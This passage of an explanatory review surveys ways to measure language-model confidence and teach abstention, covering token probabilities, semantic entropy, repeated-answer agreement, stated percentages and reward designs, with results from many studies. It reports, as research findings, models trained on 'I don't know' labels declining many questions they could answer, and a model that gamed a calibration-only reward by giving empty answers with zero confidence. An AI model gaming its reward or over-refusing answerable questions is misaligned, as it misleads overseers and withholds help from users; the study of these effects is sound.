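| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia transferred very well to arithmetic but poorly to most other subjects. Training on more subjects helped even with maths word problems, which were not in the training data. Calibration transferred worse than ranking. On the passage test, the trivia-trained version gave nearly every question a low score, and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 from always reporting 50%. A developer who trained a probe on drug facts would therefore need to test it again before using it on tax deadlines.

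P(IK) rose when the prompt contained a relevant document, which is useful for a system that looks up medicine leaflets. But P(IK) partly measures how hard a question is for any model. When Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability, each predicted its own correct answers only somewhat better than the other's.

### Token probabilities on medical exam questions

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared token probability with stated confidence. The researchers gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. They asked each model for an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and recorded the probability of the letter. The main runs took place in May and June 2024, so newer models have replaced all nine.

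The models' typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100, whether or not their answers were correct. Token probability had a higher AUROC than stated confidence for every model. The last two columns show the accuracy of answers above and below the token-probability threshold that best separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Accuracy above threshold | Accuracy below threshold |
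|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73% | 45% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |

GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly. Out of 1,000 such questions, answering only those that pass its token-probability threshold would give about 703 correct answers and 14 wrong ones. If a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9 and an abstention scores 0, the total is 577. The best threshold on stated confidence would give about 326, and answering everything would give −100. These totals are somewhat optimistic, because Bentegeac and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same questions they used to report the results.

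The probabilities still needed rescaling. GPT-4o's best threshold rounds to 100%, so an operator who set it at 90% would have let more errors through. Every model tended to be overconfident, and the small ones were the worst calibrated. Calibration error, measured with equally filled bins, was above 0.40 for Phi-3-Mini and below 0.10 for GPT-4o. Perplexity over the whole reply separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probability of the answer letter alone, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.84 for Llama 3.1-70b. Most of the reply was a fixed template unrelated to the medical question.

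Token probability also did better with larger models and familiar languages. On exam questions from mainland China, its AUROC was 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8b, only slightly better than chance. Exam questions suit the method because each has one correct option and usually includes the facts needed to choose it. When Gao and colleagues used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to estimate whether real hospital patients had a disease, the scores were no better than chance.

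### Where single-pass scores fail

Many operators can't get token probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues left Claude and Gemini out of their study because neither model's API provided these probabilities at the time. Operators without them can use only the text that the model returns.

Even when token probabilities are available, a single score for a long answer can't show which of its claims is doubtful. Scoring each claim separately helps only partly, because every token probability depends on the text before it. Suppose the model wrongly writes that a child weighs 20 kilograms and then calculates a dose at 15 mg per kilogram. It may give "300 mg" a probability of 0.99, because that is the correct dose for the weight it wrote. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider both confidence and correctness still undefined for open-ended answers.

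Reasoning models cause a similar problem. The first token of a reasoned reply might be "Let" or "The", and its probability provides almost no information about the conclusion. The probability of the final answer is also misleading, because the reasoning has nearly determined the answer by then. Suppose a model chooses option A in 60% of runs and option B in the other 40%, and the final letter has a probability of 0.99 in each run. A single run then gives a confidence of 0.99 for an answer that at least 40% of other runs would contradict.

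## Confidence from agreement among repeated answers

Asking a model the same question several times can reveal disagreement that may not be apparent from the probabilities in a single run. Researchers call the practice of giving the most common answer self-consistency. If the model chooses option A in six of ten runs, the operator can use 0.6 as the confidence score for A. This share is the simplest score based on agreement, and it needs only the text of the answers, so it also works without token probabilities.

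Runs differ because sampling is random. The temperature, which divides the logits as in temperature scaling, controls how much they differ. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token, so ten answers would match even if they were doubtful. Ten is a small sample even at a suitable temperature. If the model gives a different answer in 10% of runs, ten samples will miss it 35% of the time.

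### Semantic entropy

Counting letters is easy, but free-text answers rarely repeat word for word. "At most 4,000 mg a day" and "no more than four grams in 24 hours" should count as agreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper in *Nature*, sampled ten answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how widely the answers were spread over the groups:

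SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of group c. If token probabilities are available, the system adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group and divides by the total for all groups. Otherwise, it uses the share of samples in each group, which performed about as well.

Suppose six of ten answers say that an adult may take a second tablet now, three say to wait, and one says never to take it. The semantic entropy is

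−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

in nats, the unit for entropy with natural logarithms. Ten answers with one meaning give 0, and ten with different meanings give 2.30. Unlike the majority share, entropy also depends on how the minority splits. Six answers against four give 0.67, while six against four that all differ from each other give 1.23.

Entropy is a property of the question, so the 0.90 applies equally to the majority answer and to the lone "never". It also isn't a probability, so an operator can't compare it directly with a 90% threshold. Platt scaling on a calibration set can convert it into a probability.

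### How entailment forms the groups

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Farquhar and colleagues put two answers in the same group only if each entails the other in the context of the question. "You must wait at least six hours" entails "you must wait at least four hours", but not the reverse, so these two belong in different groups. A rule that required entailment in only one direction would group them together and hide a disagreement about how long to wait between doses.

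The procedure compares each answer in turn with the first answer in every existing group. The new answer joins a group if the two answers entail each other, and starts a new group if it matches none. A second language model checks for entailment. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5, whose results agreed well with those of human raters.

Strict grouping can split answers that agree for practical purposes. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one sample said 1998 and two said 1 October 1998. The date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method formed two groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer. Whether such a difference matters depends on the question, since the year is precise enough for a quiz but not for a court deadline.

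Graph-based methods score how similar each pair of answers is, rather than deciding only whether the two mean the same thing. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes one that averages each pair's entailment scores in the two directions and then estimates the number of distinct meanings, which need not be a whole number. With a score of 1 for entailment and 0 for none, its formula gives about 1.3 meanings for the three BSkyB answers, where strict grouping counts two.

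### What agreement detects

Semantic entropy is meant to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right protein variant in one run and a wrong one in the next. When asked about the protein STARD10, Llama 2 described a different function in every sample.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.687 for a probe on hidden activations. The probe did worse when it was trained on a different set of questions from the one it was tested on. Semantic entropy needs no such training, which is an advantage for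 a service whose users ask unpredictable questions. However, the models date from 2023 and P(True) improved with model size, so the gap may be smaller today.

Different confidence methods also disagree about which questions are doubtful. Chen and colleagues compared the 10% of science questions that each method rated most uncertain for one open model with 32 billion parameters. The overlap they report implies that P(True) flagged only about 15 of every 100 questions flagged by semantic entropy, when two unrelated methods would share 10 by chance. The scores also depend on the number of samples, the temperature, the prompt and how strictly answers are grouped, so an operator who changes any of these has to choose the threshold again.

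### Checking a long answer claim by claim

Two accurate biographies of the same person can cover different parts of their life, so comparing whole paragraphs would show disagreement where there is none. Regenerating one sentence at a time has the same problem, because one version may describe the person's family and the next their profession.

Farquhar and colleagues instead had a language model split each biography into factual claims and write questions that each claim would answer. The original model answered each question three more times. The system computed semantic entropy over these answers together with the original claim, and averaged the result over all the questions for that claim. They tested the method on 150 claims that GPT-4 made about 21 people with little biographical material online. The method identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true,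 and better than a version of P(True) adapted to paragraphs. P(True) did slightly better only when the system rejected more than about 20% of the claims.

For dosing advice, each question must include the drug and the patient's age or weight, because "What is the largest single dose?" has no stable answer without them. The method also can't score a warning that the reply left out, because there is no claim to check. If a reply contains seven claims, and each needs two questions answered three times, checking it takes 42 extra answers, plus the model calls needed to write the questions and compare the answers' meanings.

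### Stated, repeated and combined confidence

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, compared agreement among repeated answers with stated confidence on 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean ultrasound society's quizzes. Each case combined medical images with a short history, and the median human accuracy was 59%. Each of four models answered every case 20 times, stating its confidence from 0 to 100% each time.

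Han and colleagues also devised a hybrid score. For each answer, they multiply the share of runs that gave it by the average confidence stated in those runs, then take the highest result across answers. If 12 of 20 runs give an answer with an average confidence of 80%, that answer scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. In the table, "stated" is the confidence from the first run and "majority" is the share of runs that gave the most common answer.

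| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, majority | AUROC, hybrid | ECE, stated | ECE, majority | ECE, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Agreement was much more useful than stated confidence for Gemini, but not for Claude. Most of these differences are uncertain because there were only 94 cases. The 95% interval for Gemini's hybrid AUROC runs from 0.73 to 0.92, which includes Gemini's majority score. Han and colleagues also designed the hybrid after seeing the data, and say it needs testing on other cases.

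The hybrid may have lower calibration error simply because it lowers confidence. Multiplying two numbers below 1 gives a result smaller than either, and these models were overconfident, so almost any reduction would have helped. The same formula would make calibration worse for an underconfident model.

Repeating the question did little for accuracy. Taking the majority answer from 20 runs raised Claude's score from 46 correct cases to 52, but Gemini's fell from 70 to 68, a difference that could be due to chance. Han and colleagues suggest that Gemini tended to repeat its mistakes, which a majority vote can't correct.

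### Cost and cheaper approximations

Han and colleagues found that about ten runs were enough for stable results. With GPT-5, one run took 71 seconds on average, and ten took nearly 16 minutes. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait, but the operator would still pay for about 64,000 tokens instead of 6,300. Ten runs of GPT-4o took only about a minute, but its agreement scores were not significantly better than chance at identifying its errors.

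Taking fewer samples reduces computation but makes it easier to miss alternative answers. The SimpleQA experiment described earlier used two samples. If an alternative appears in 10% of runs, two samples will both miss it 81% of the time. A system can also sample adaptively, stopping early if the first few answers agree and continuing if they don't. This reduces computation most on questions the model answers consistently, including those where it consistently gives the same wrong answer.

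Other approximations replace part of the procedure. Semantic entropy probes, which *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) cites, learn to predict semantic entropy from the hidden activations of a single run. One module of *SelfCheck-Eval* keeps the repeated samples but replaces the entailment model with word counts. It counts how often each word of the reply, or a close synonym, occurs across the samples, and treats rare words as signs of error. Counting takes little compute but ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "Take the tablet, do not wait" from "wait, do not take the tablet".

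### Agreement on a shared error

If a model has learned a common misconception, it may give the same wrong answer every time. Semantic entropy is then zero, and grouping the answers more finely or sampling more of them will not help. Farquhar and colleagues exclude these errors from those they claim to detect. Chen and colleagues go further and argue that mainstream uncertainty methods measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent, which may create "a deceptive sense of safety".

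Agreement can still be good evidence of correctness, provided that the model is usually right about that kind of question. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove a version of this for questions with one correct answer. Suppose a model puts at least 95% of its probability on one answer in 80% of cases. Let the average loss be the average of −ln(probability given to the correct answer). Whenever a 95% answer is wrong, the correct one has a probability of at most 5%, so the loss is at least −ln 0.05, or about 3. If the average loss over all questions is 0.3, the share of these confident answers that are wrong can't exceed

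0.3 / (3 × 0.8) = 12.5%

When the average loss is 2.4 or more, the limit reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. Agreement is therefore least reliable on questions that are hard for the model, which are the ones where an operator most needs a warning.

In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) measured how often this happens in medicine. They used an existing system in which a model answers each multiple-choice question eight times, with reasons. If the answers differ, the system searches medical texts for evidence on the disputed points and asks the model again, for up to eight rounds. Their main model was Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters.

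On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the first vote was unanimous for 59% of questions, and 100 of those 746 unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. The error rate for unanimous first votes was 17.7% and 22.3% on two other medical tests, and 79.0% on MedXpertQA, an expert-level test. But agreement did help predict correctness on MedQA, where the error rate rose to 58.2% for questions that took four rounds to settle.

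Agreement in the last round was almost useless as a measure of confidence. The system stops as soon as all eight answers match, so every question that reaches agreement ends with the same score, however it got there. From the second round on, the prompt also includes an instruction to answer "towards lower entropy", so the system partly creates the agreement that an operator might take as evidence.

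### Testing a unanimous answer

Wang and colleagues propose ProbeGuard, which uses the record of how the eight answers came to agree. For every question, it combines 34 measurements from the system's log, such as how quickly the votes converged, whether a minority answer persisted and whether new searches kept finding the same documents. A unanimous first vote leaves almost no such history, so ProbeGuard also examines it in two other ways.

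The method first checks whether the eight sets of reasons support each other. It extracts the concluding claim from the end of each explanation, scores how strongly the claims in each of the 28 pairs entail each other, and keeps the lower of the two directions' scores. The average is high when the reasons agree. Wang and colleagues call this measure "rationale semantic entropy", although it measures mutual support without an entropy formula. Counting groups of claims had worked slightly less well, because on the most suspicious questions every claim ended up in its own group. The check had an AUROC of only 0.587 on MedQA. One likely weakness is that a concluding claim may only restate the chosen option, as it does in their worked example, and then the comparison barely tests the reasoning.

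ProbeGuard then challenges the answer. The model writes two to four search queries for evidence against it, the system retrieves up to eight documents, and the model answers eight more times with those documents in the prompt. The model is instructed to re-examine the answer but change it only if the evidence warrants it. The score is the share of new answers that keep the original choice.

In one case, the question described a patient who developed pneumonia after a week in hospital for a stroke. The hospital stay was the decisive fact, but all eight answers named *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, the usual cause outside hospital. The queries were about pneumonia caught in hospital, and with the retrieved documents all eight new answers switched to *Staphylococcus aureus*, the correct option.

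Such rescues were uncommon. On MedQA, the challenge overturned the majority for 14.0% of the wrong unanimous answers and 4.2% of the correct ones. In Wang and colleagues' controls, the sceptical instructions without documents overturned nothing, and irrelevant documents overturned 1.0% of the wrong answers. The counter-evidence with neutral instructions overturned 12.0% of the wrong answers and 3.6% of the correct ones, so the content of the documents explains most of the effect.

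The table gives the AUROC of several scores on MedQA. In the last row, the figure for all questions comes from the log, and the figure for unanimous votes combines the check on reasons with the challenge.

| Confidence score | All questions | Unanimous first votes only |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in the final round | 0.512 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the first eight answers | 0.681 | 0.5 |
| Stated confidence | 0.585 | 0.599 |
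| P(True) | 0.602 | 0.602 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.400 | 0.680 |
| ProbeGuard | 0.696 | 0.685 |

ProbeGuard reaches an AUROC of 0.696, compared with 0.512 for final agreement, but the entropy of the first eight answers reaches 0.681 without the rest of the log. ProbeGuard adds more on unanimous votes, where entropy is always zero. Even there, average token log-probability does almost as well with a fraction of the computation, although it was worse than chance over all questions. Combining log-probability with ProbeGuard's two checks raised the AUROC to 0.730. The challenge takes a median of 114 seconds, on top of the 72 needed to answer.

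An AUROC near 0.7 is too low to identify individual errors reliably. If the system withheld every unanimous answer that the challenge overturned, it would remove about 14 of the 100 wrong answers and about 27 of the 646 correct ones. With 1 point for a correct answer, −9 for an error and 0 for abstaining, the total score would improve from −254 to −155, which is still worse than always abstaining.

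A stricter threshold does better. Wang and colleagues used a statistical test to choose one intended to keep errors below 15%, and the system then answered 55% of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9.0%. At the same penalty, 100 such answers score +10, while 100 unanimous answers without any check score −34. So for a cautious service, using the method to answer about a third of all MedQA questions can be slightly better than answering none, with a clinician taking the rest. Error rates were higher in some specialties, such as emergency medicine, where 19.1% of the answers given were wrong, although that figure is based on only 42 unanimous questions.

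Wang and colleagues tested three models with about 8 billion parameters each, far fewer than leading models have, and used only multiple-choice questions. The challenge overturned wrong answers more often than correct ones in all three models. But Meta's Llama 3.1 changed up to 28.3% of its correct unanimous answers, so an operator would have to set the threshold separately for each model. Nobody has shown how well the method works on free-text advice or with a leading model.

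### Several acceptable answers

Even a well-informed model can give different answers in different runs when a question has more than one plausible answer. Tomov and colleagues contrast two questions about diabetes. The question of what someone with type 1 diabetes lacks has only one correct answer, insulin. But "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several plausible answers, including metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors.

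Tomov and colleagues give the example of a question about one essential component of the fire triangle, where heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. A model that names each a third of the time has a semantic entropy of 1.10 and is always right. A model that divides its answers evenly among three possible dates for a person's birthday has the same entropy but is wrong at least two thirds of the time. They prove that no formula based only on the spread of a model's answers can tell such cases apart, because the same spread can match one true distribution perfectly and be far from another.

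They tested this on 3,021 questions, many with several correct answers. They estimated the true distribution of answers to each question from how often English Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the question's key terms, and defined a model's lack of knowledge as the distance between its distribution and the true one. They then measured how well each method ranked questions by this distance, using a score similar to AUROC. Across six open models, semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on trivia questions with a single answer, but between 0.52 and 0.67 on the new questions. Probes and comparisons between different models also did poorly on the new questions.

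This definition of knowledge is stricter than an adviser needs. Under it, a model that always answers "oxygen" counts as ignorant of heat and fuel, even though its answer is always right. How often Wikipedia mentions a diabetes drug is also a poor guide to how often doctors should prescribe it, even though Tomov and colleagues got similar distributions from other collections of text. The results show that a threshold tuned on single-answer trivia could make a model withhold sound advice whenever a patient has several reasonable options, but they don't show that entropy is equally bad at predicting whether a given answer is acceptable.

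Tomov and colleagues leave out questions that are ambiguous because a fact is missing. For these, Liu and colleagues describe a method that generates several clarified versions of the question and compares the answers. For the paracetamol question, one version might put the first tablet an hour ago and another eight hours ago. If every answer is "wait" for the first version and "yes" for the second, the combined entropy is 0.69 but the entropy within each version is zero. All the disagreement comes from the missing time, so the system should ask for it. If the answers split evenly within each version instead, knowing the time wouldn't help. The method works only if the model identifies the missing fact. A model that assumes the first tablet was hours ago can approve the second tablet in all ten runs.

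## Stated confidence and training models to decline

An operator can ask the model how confident it is, rather than sample ten answers. This adds only a few tokens to a single reply and works with any chatbot.

### Asking for a percentage or a grade

A typical prompt asks for an answer, then for a number from 0 to 100 giving the chance that the answer is correct. Other prompts ask for a confidence level (low, medium or high) or tell the model to hedge in its own words if it is unsure.

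An operator can compare a percentage directly with a threshold, but verbal expressions of confidence must first be converted into numbers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists three ways to do this. People can assign a value to each phrase, the operator can learn the values from a calibration set, or a second language model can score the phrase in context, for example by converting "I am not very sure" to 0.3. The third option is convenient but imprecise. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), language models rank probability words in much the same order as people do but attach distorted probabilities to them.

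Models' stated percentages tend to cluster at a few high, round values, as they did in Dai and Wang's test. One likely reason is that models imitate people, who favour figures like 90% and 95% when they write down their confidence. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites results suggesting that stated scores copy the language of the training text instead of reflecting the model's uncertainty. Another likely reason is that ordinary training for correct answers gives the same reward whether the model states 60% or 100%, so it doesn't push the number down.

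Early studies disagreed about how useful a model's stated confidence is. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to attach "61%" or "medium confidence" to its answers to sums such as 952 − 55. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, summarise the two best-known studies that followed. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on human feedback stated percentages that were better calibrated than their token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that models' stated confidence was too high. Both findings can be true because post-training often makes token probabilities less well calibrated, so even overconfident percentages can be better calibrated than they are.

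### Eighty models compared

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared three confidence scores on 80 models with 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters, using MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test than MMLU. All three scores came from the same reply. The prompt asked for a short analysis, an answer letter and a percentage, and told the model to hedge if it was uncertain. The first score was the stated percentage, and the second was the length-normalised probability of the whole reply. For the third, which measured hedging, the researchers deleted the percentage and had Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rate how certain the remaining words sounded. Llama's instructions included examples, such as 0.8 for an answer that began with "I think".

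| Model | Accuracy | ECE, percentage | ECE, tokens | ECE, hedges | AUROC, percentage | AUROC, tokens | AUROC, hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.8% | 0.663 | 0.579 | 0.356 | 0.526 | 0.570 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.7% | 0.320 | 0.363 | 0.299 | 0.712 | 0.572 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 84.0% | 0.073 | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.764 | 0.785 | 0.765 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.166 | 0.748 | 0.684 | 0.748 |
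| DeepSeek-reasoner | 84.6% | 0.055 | – | 0.094 | 0.776 | – | 0.741 |

Averaged over all 80 models, hedges had the best ECE and AUROC, both roughly 10% better than the runner-up's, so Tao and colleagues recommend them. But most of that lead comes from small models, which makes the average misleading for anyone choosing a capable one. Qwen3-0.6B often ignored the instructions. The judge gave those replies low confidence and most of them were wrong, so hedges scored well because the judge was in effect detecting botched replies. For GPT-4.1, hedges and percentages ranked answers equally well, and for DeepSeek-reasoner the percentage was better on both measures. The study also dropped an average of 17% of replies because a script couldn't extract the answer or the confidence.

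Larger models' stated confidence was better calibrated, but not much lower. Across the standard Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 25% to 70%, while accuracy plus ECE stayed between 89% and 93%. That sum equals a model's average stated confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. On this assumption, average stated confidence was about 90% at every model size, and calibration improved because accuracy rose.

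The same arithmetic applies to reasoning. Switching on reasoning mode in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised accuracy from 58.7% to 84.0% but left the implied average confidence at about 91%, so the gap between them shrank because accuracy rose. Tao and colleagues report that reasoning improves uncertainty estimates without needing higher accuracy. The better evidence for this is the AUROC of the stated percentages, which rose from 0.712 to 0.764, since a model that always gave the same percentage could not produce that result. Average AUROC was also more than 10% higher in subjects such as maths, physics and health than in law, history, philosophy and psychology, so a legal service should be wary of results from maths tests.

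In Tao and colleagues' full results, post-training lowered the ECE of the stated percentage but raised that of the token probabilities in all six Qwen3 models with both a base and a post-trained version. Tao and colleagues nevertheless say that post-training improved all three scores. These results agree with Tian's, and with the damage to token probabilities that OpenAI reported for GPT-4.

### An internal estimate or a learned manner

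A model that gives "90%" as its confidence in every answer has learned a way of phrasing answers, but it may still have an internal estimate of whether each one is correct. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) altered and blocked a model's internal activations to find out where the stated number comes from. They found that the model gathers information from the tokens of its answer, stores an assessment at the first position after the answer, and retrieves it when writing the number. This assessment predicted the stated number better than token probabilities alone. The number therefore comes from an earlier assessment that reflects more than how fluent the answer was.

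Stated confidence can still be a poor guide to correctness. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that it was uninformative in Google's small Gemma 3 4B, even though the entropy of the token probabilities from a single run separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better. The paper also cites work by Miao and Ungar in which the signal that tracks correctness and the signal that drives the stated number point in unrelated directions inside the model. If so, the model has useful information that is not reflected in the number it writes. Training might then connect the two, which would be easier than teaching the model new facts.

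### Rewarding an accurate percentage

Damani and colleagues train a model to state its confidence by changing the reward. The model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer, analyses what could be wrong with it, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

c − (q − c)²

which is one point for a correct answer, minus the squared error used in the Brier score. A correct answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

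p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model gets the highest average score by reporting its true chance of being correct. That score is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct scores 0.49 on average if the model reports a confidence of 0.7, and 0.43 if it reports 0.95. An answer with a 40% chance scores at most 0.16 on average.

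The first term matters because a reward for calibration alone is easy to exploit. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 has no squared error. When Damani and colleagues removed the point for correctness and trained on the whole reply, the model learned to write empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy.

Even with the point for correctness, the logarithmic score can reward a nonsense answer more than an honest one. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right and the model states that confidence, its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a nonsense answer with zero confidence earns 0. The nonsense answer has the higher expected reward whenever the honest answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. In a toy task where the model had to predict the next draw from five options, training with the logarithmic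 score led it to give an invalid option almost every time, while training with the squared error led it to get 34.4% right. On real questions, the model didn't fall into giving invalid answers, and the logarithmic score led to only slightly lower accuracy than the squared error, at 59.5% compared with 62.1%.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that low confidence would often be justified. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

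| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other sets | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

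After training for correctness only, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at identifying its errors. Nearly all the confidence values were above 90%. The model looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because about 90% of its answers there happened to be right. The new reward produced a wider spread of confidence values and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

Calibration improved more than discrimination. Always stating 62% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.235 on HotpotQA, and the trained model scored 0.21. Outside HotpotQA, an ECE of 0.21 would still be far too high for an operator relying on a 90% threshold. Damani and colleagues also summed the model's confidence across its different answers to the same question. Since only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. It was close to 1 on HotpotQA but above 1 on other datasets, so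 the model remains somewhat overconfident on unfamiliar questions.

Instructions alone improved calibration much less than training with the new reward did. The model trained only for correctness had an ECE of 0.37 on HotpotQA, which fell to 0.34 when it was told to analyse its uncertainty. The model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without the written analysis, and leaving the analysis out shortened its replies from 249 tokens to 113.

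This reward never teaches a model to abstain, because the expected reward for an honest attempt is p², which is never below the zero earned by abstaining. The operator still applies the threshold to the model's stated confidence afterwards.

### Training on "I don't know" labels

The oldest direct way to teach a model to abstain is supervised fine-tuning. A developer runs the model on a set of questions, grades its answers, changes the target answer to "I don't know" for each question it got wrong, and fine-tunes the model on the result.

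The labels reflect what the model could answer before training, but fine-tuning changes that. Suppose a model initially gets a question about a drug interaction right in four runs out of ten, so the developer labels it "I don't know". Training on other pharmacology questions might raise that to seven out of ten, but the model would still be trained to decline the question. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) measured this effect by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on the questions it already answered best. Accuracy rose on 69% of the questions that the model had initially got right less than half the time. The paper attributes much of the excessive abstention that follows to these outdated labels.

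*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) compares such training with a reward-based method. For every question, the model writes ten answers and marks each one "sure" or "unsure". A smaller model groups the answers by meaning. "Sure" earns a point if at least five of the ten answers fall in the same group, and "unsure" earns one if fewer do. Because the groups come from the current model's answers, they stay up to date as training changes the model. A further reward for correct answers discourages the model from consistently giving the same false answer.

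The table gives the share of all questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, with "unsure" counting as an abstention. Both methods trained the model only on Pararel, a set of questions about simple factual relations.

| Training | Pararel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 68.4% | 37.1% | 65.3% |
| "I don't know" labels (R-Tuning) | 40.5% | 26.3% | 10.8% | 14.6% |
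| Semantic-confidence reward | 59.4% | 61.7% | 21.7% | 52.4% |

On Pararel, the model trained on labels scored 79.0 on An and Xu's combined measure of answering known questions and declining unknown ones, compared with 74.3 for the model trained with the reward. On the other three sets, the model trained on labels had learned to decline in general, and gave 62% to 78% fewer correct answers than before. The model trained with the reward gave 10% to 42% fewer, which is better but still means it withheld a lot of knowledge.

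Stale labels can't explain the whole difference. An and Xu also compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on the same fixed labels, this time based on semantic entropy. The supervised model answered 24.0% of TriviaQA and 9.2% of SciQ correctly, compared with 47.3% and 46.4% for the reinforcement-learning model. Since the labels were equally old in both cases, much of the harm seems to come from supervised imitation itself.

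Like other measures based on agreement, this reward fails when the model repeats the same misconception every time, because it then gives the model the confidence point for saying "sure".

Training order can also matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests and to decline questions beyond their knowledge. Teaching the safety refusals second preserved general ability and the number of correct answers. Teaching them first substantially reduced both, and this is the order a developer uses when adding abstention to a finished, safety-trained chatbot.

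### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning can also teach abstention directly, using the scoring rule described earlier as the reward. But training with a single penalty fixes the threshold for abstaining, so an operator who needs a different threshold has to train another model.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a single model to work at any threshold. They put a random threshold in each prompt and set the penalty to match, but the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold. It abstained too much even when the threshold was zero.

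They then had the model state a confidence and applied the threshold afterwards. The reward was the average score the model would earn across thresholds from 0 to 1. If every threshold is equally likely, this average is 2qc − q², the same reward that Damani and colleagues use. Training on this reward therefore prepares a model for all thresholds at once, which makes it a natural choice for a developer who doesn't know how much harm an error will do.

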